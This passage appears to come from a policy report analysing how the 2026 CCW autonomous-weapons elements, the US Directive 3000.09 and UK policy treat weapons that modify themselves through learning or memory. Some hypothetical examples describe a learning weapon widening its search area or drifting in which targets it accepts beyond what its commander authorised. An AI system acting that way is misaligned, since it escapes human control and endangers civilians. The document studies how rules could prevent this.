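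This is a natural reading, because a drone that steers around a storm changes its route but not its target types or time limit, and a clause that forbade this would make autonomous flight almost impossible. But under this reading, how much the clause restricts a weapon depends heavily on the original authorisation. One commander might authorise attacks on tanks within 10 square kilometres for an hour, while another might authorise attacks on any military vehicle in a province for a month. The second weapon would hardly ever need to modify its parameters, so it could comply with paragraph 36(d) more easily. Other measures in the text therefore have to limit how broad the authorisation is.

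Türkiye added that references to human judgement and control should not require constant direct control of a weapon. It also said that nothing in the report should oblige states to share source code or training data. States have understandable reasons to keep both secret, but outsiders would then have little chance of checking whether a weapon can modify itself. Changes to a drone's recogniser can't be seen from outside, though observers might see the drone leave its permitted area.

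The elements are not a treaty, and Türkiye said it accepted them only on the understanding that they create no new obligations. In its statement, it named several paragraphs that use "must", but not paragraph 36. That suggests the clause kept the weaker "should" of the December draft, though Türkiye did not say the list was complete.

The September revision also dropped a paragraph about making, acquiring and transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully. Under the December version, states were to refrain from all three, except for training and for developing countermeasures. The Chair removed the paragraph because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like treaty language, and "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal. It matters a good deal for learning weapons, because developers decide whether a weapon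 can modify itself long before a commander receives it.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

In its report, the GGE recommended that the convention's Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a treaty and said another round of discussion would not settle the open questions. It also complained that a few delegations had forced through late changes, some of them fundamental.

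The conference ran from 16 November into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the conference gave the GGE two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument, but did not agree to negotiate a treaty. States will decide only at the end whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. It is unclear from news accounts whether the conference formally endorsed the September elements.

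Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, said that some countries had objected to the verb "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate" (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). He expects countries to work out in the next stage which weapons the law of war forbids and which it allows under regulation. A weapon that learns in the field could end up in either group, depending on what it can learn.

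Jurist names the United States and Russia as the main opponents of a treaty mandate. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers these weapons. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the block to Russia alone. Under the consensus rule, either country's objection would have been enough to block the mandate.

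Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the call for a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating it. Edwards reports that the coalition's director told Newsweek that only about a dozen states opposed binding rules, including Israel, the United States and Russia. These figures come from campaigners, but accounts of the conference agree that most governments wanted something binding.

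Russia had set out its reasoning in September. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions, expected autonomous weapons to reduce harm in some respects, and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. Every side in Geneva correctly accepts that the law already applies, but this claim is weakest on self-modification. Article 36 requires a review of new weapons but sets no threshold for how much an existing weapon must change to count as new, and some states have never accepted the treaty that contains it. An agreed threshold would fill a gap, even in a voluntary text.

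### National rules on software changes

Some states have stricter rules of their own. In the US, the Pentagon's January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 does not ban weapons that learn, but it requires a weapon to go through testing and evaluation again if its operating state changes, for example because of machine learning. The new tests must show that the weapon has kept its safety features and still works as intended.

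That trigger is broader than the one in Geneva because it covers changes inside the software as well as changes to the mission's limits. Read strictly, it would make unrestricted learning in the field impractical, because a recogniser that adjusted itself every minute would need new tests every minute. A developer might reply that small adjustments leave the weapon in the same operating state, in which case the rule would have much the same problem as the word "significantly".

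The directive also has a rule similar to the mission-parameters clause. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the intentions of its commander and operators. If it can't, as with the drone that would extend its search to the next valley, it must stop or get an operator's input before continuing.

Under the Pentagon's 2023 directive, senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. An approved weapon needs fresh approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets come to differ substantially from those the officials reviewed. The Pentagon can waive this review for an urgent military need. It can also rewrite the directive without another state's consent, so the text is better evidence of what a national rule can require than of what the United States will always do.

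Britain's 2022 policy on military AI is more general. It rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". It accepts that people may exercise this control by setting a weapon's operating limits instead of supervising it in real time. If those limits are the main form of human control, a weapon that could change them would remove that control, so the policy seems to imply something close to paragraph 36(d).

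The United Kingdom's proposal in September was more specific about software. It suggested that states review any modification with a material impact on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. The US directive appears to require new tests after every change, which the British proposal would not, but the proposal names the functions where a learned component can do the most harm. Britain, unlike the United States, is also a party to the protocol that requires legal reviews. Australia's guide goes furthest on timing, extending the review of autonomous weapons throughout their service.

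### What the clause would and would not forbid

The table applies the likely meaning of paragraph 36(d) to the four ways a weapon's behaviour can change.

| Kind of change | Does the clause forbid it? | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model in new surroundings | No | The recogniser makes errors that testers never saw |
| Gated update | No, because people approve it | The tests before approval are too weak |
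| In situ learning | Only if the weapon materially changes a mission parameter | The recogniser learns to accept different objects |
| Change through memory | Only if the weapon materially changes a mission parameter | Stored notes alter which targets it prefers |

A frozen weapon could still violate the clause. If its hand-written software doubled the search area whenever it found no targets, the weapon would change a mission parameter without learning anything. The December wording covered this case too, because it mentioned machine learning only as an example.

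The clause constrains gated updates least, because a person intervenes each time and the clause sets no standard for how carefully they must do so. The separate measure on reviewing modified weapons constrains these updates more, since it applies whether or not anyone has changed the limits of a particular mission.

In situ learning, in which a weapon keeps learning in the field, is the hardest case. Suppose a commander authorises a weapon to attack up to two military trucks within two hours, in an area that also contains 180 civilian trucks. When people approved the weapon's recogniser, it mistook 1% of civilian trucks for military ones, or about two of the 180. After learning in the field, it mistakes 10%, or 18, even though the area, the time limit, the number of attacks and the target description "military trucks" are unchanged.

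Whether the weapon has modified its mission parameters depends on what "type of target" means. The parameters are unchanged if it means the commander's description, but the change is large and clearly material if it means the set of objects the weapon will treat as a match. The second reading fits the purpose of the clause better, because the commander can no longer foresee the effects of the attack. The first is closer to the ordinary meaning of the words, and a government that wanted to field such a weapon would probably choose it.

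The separate draft ban on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit might still cover this weapon, but someone would first have to discover that its recogniser had changed.

Memory raises the same problem and is easier to overlook. A software agent might record that the enemy has moved north and then search beyond its boundary, which the clause would forbid. But if it recorded that trucks with covered loads are usually military, it could begin to prefer them as targets without changing any limit on the mission. A rule about retraining would not cover this either, because the model's parameters would not have changed.

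The GGE could close most of this gap with wording it has already discussed. The clause could forbid a weapon from materially changing its mission parameters or how it identifies, selects or engages targets unless people have approved the change. A gun that learns to aim within a tested range would need an exception, so the drafters could let people approve the whole range in advance.
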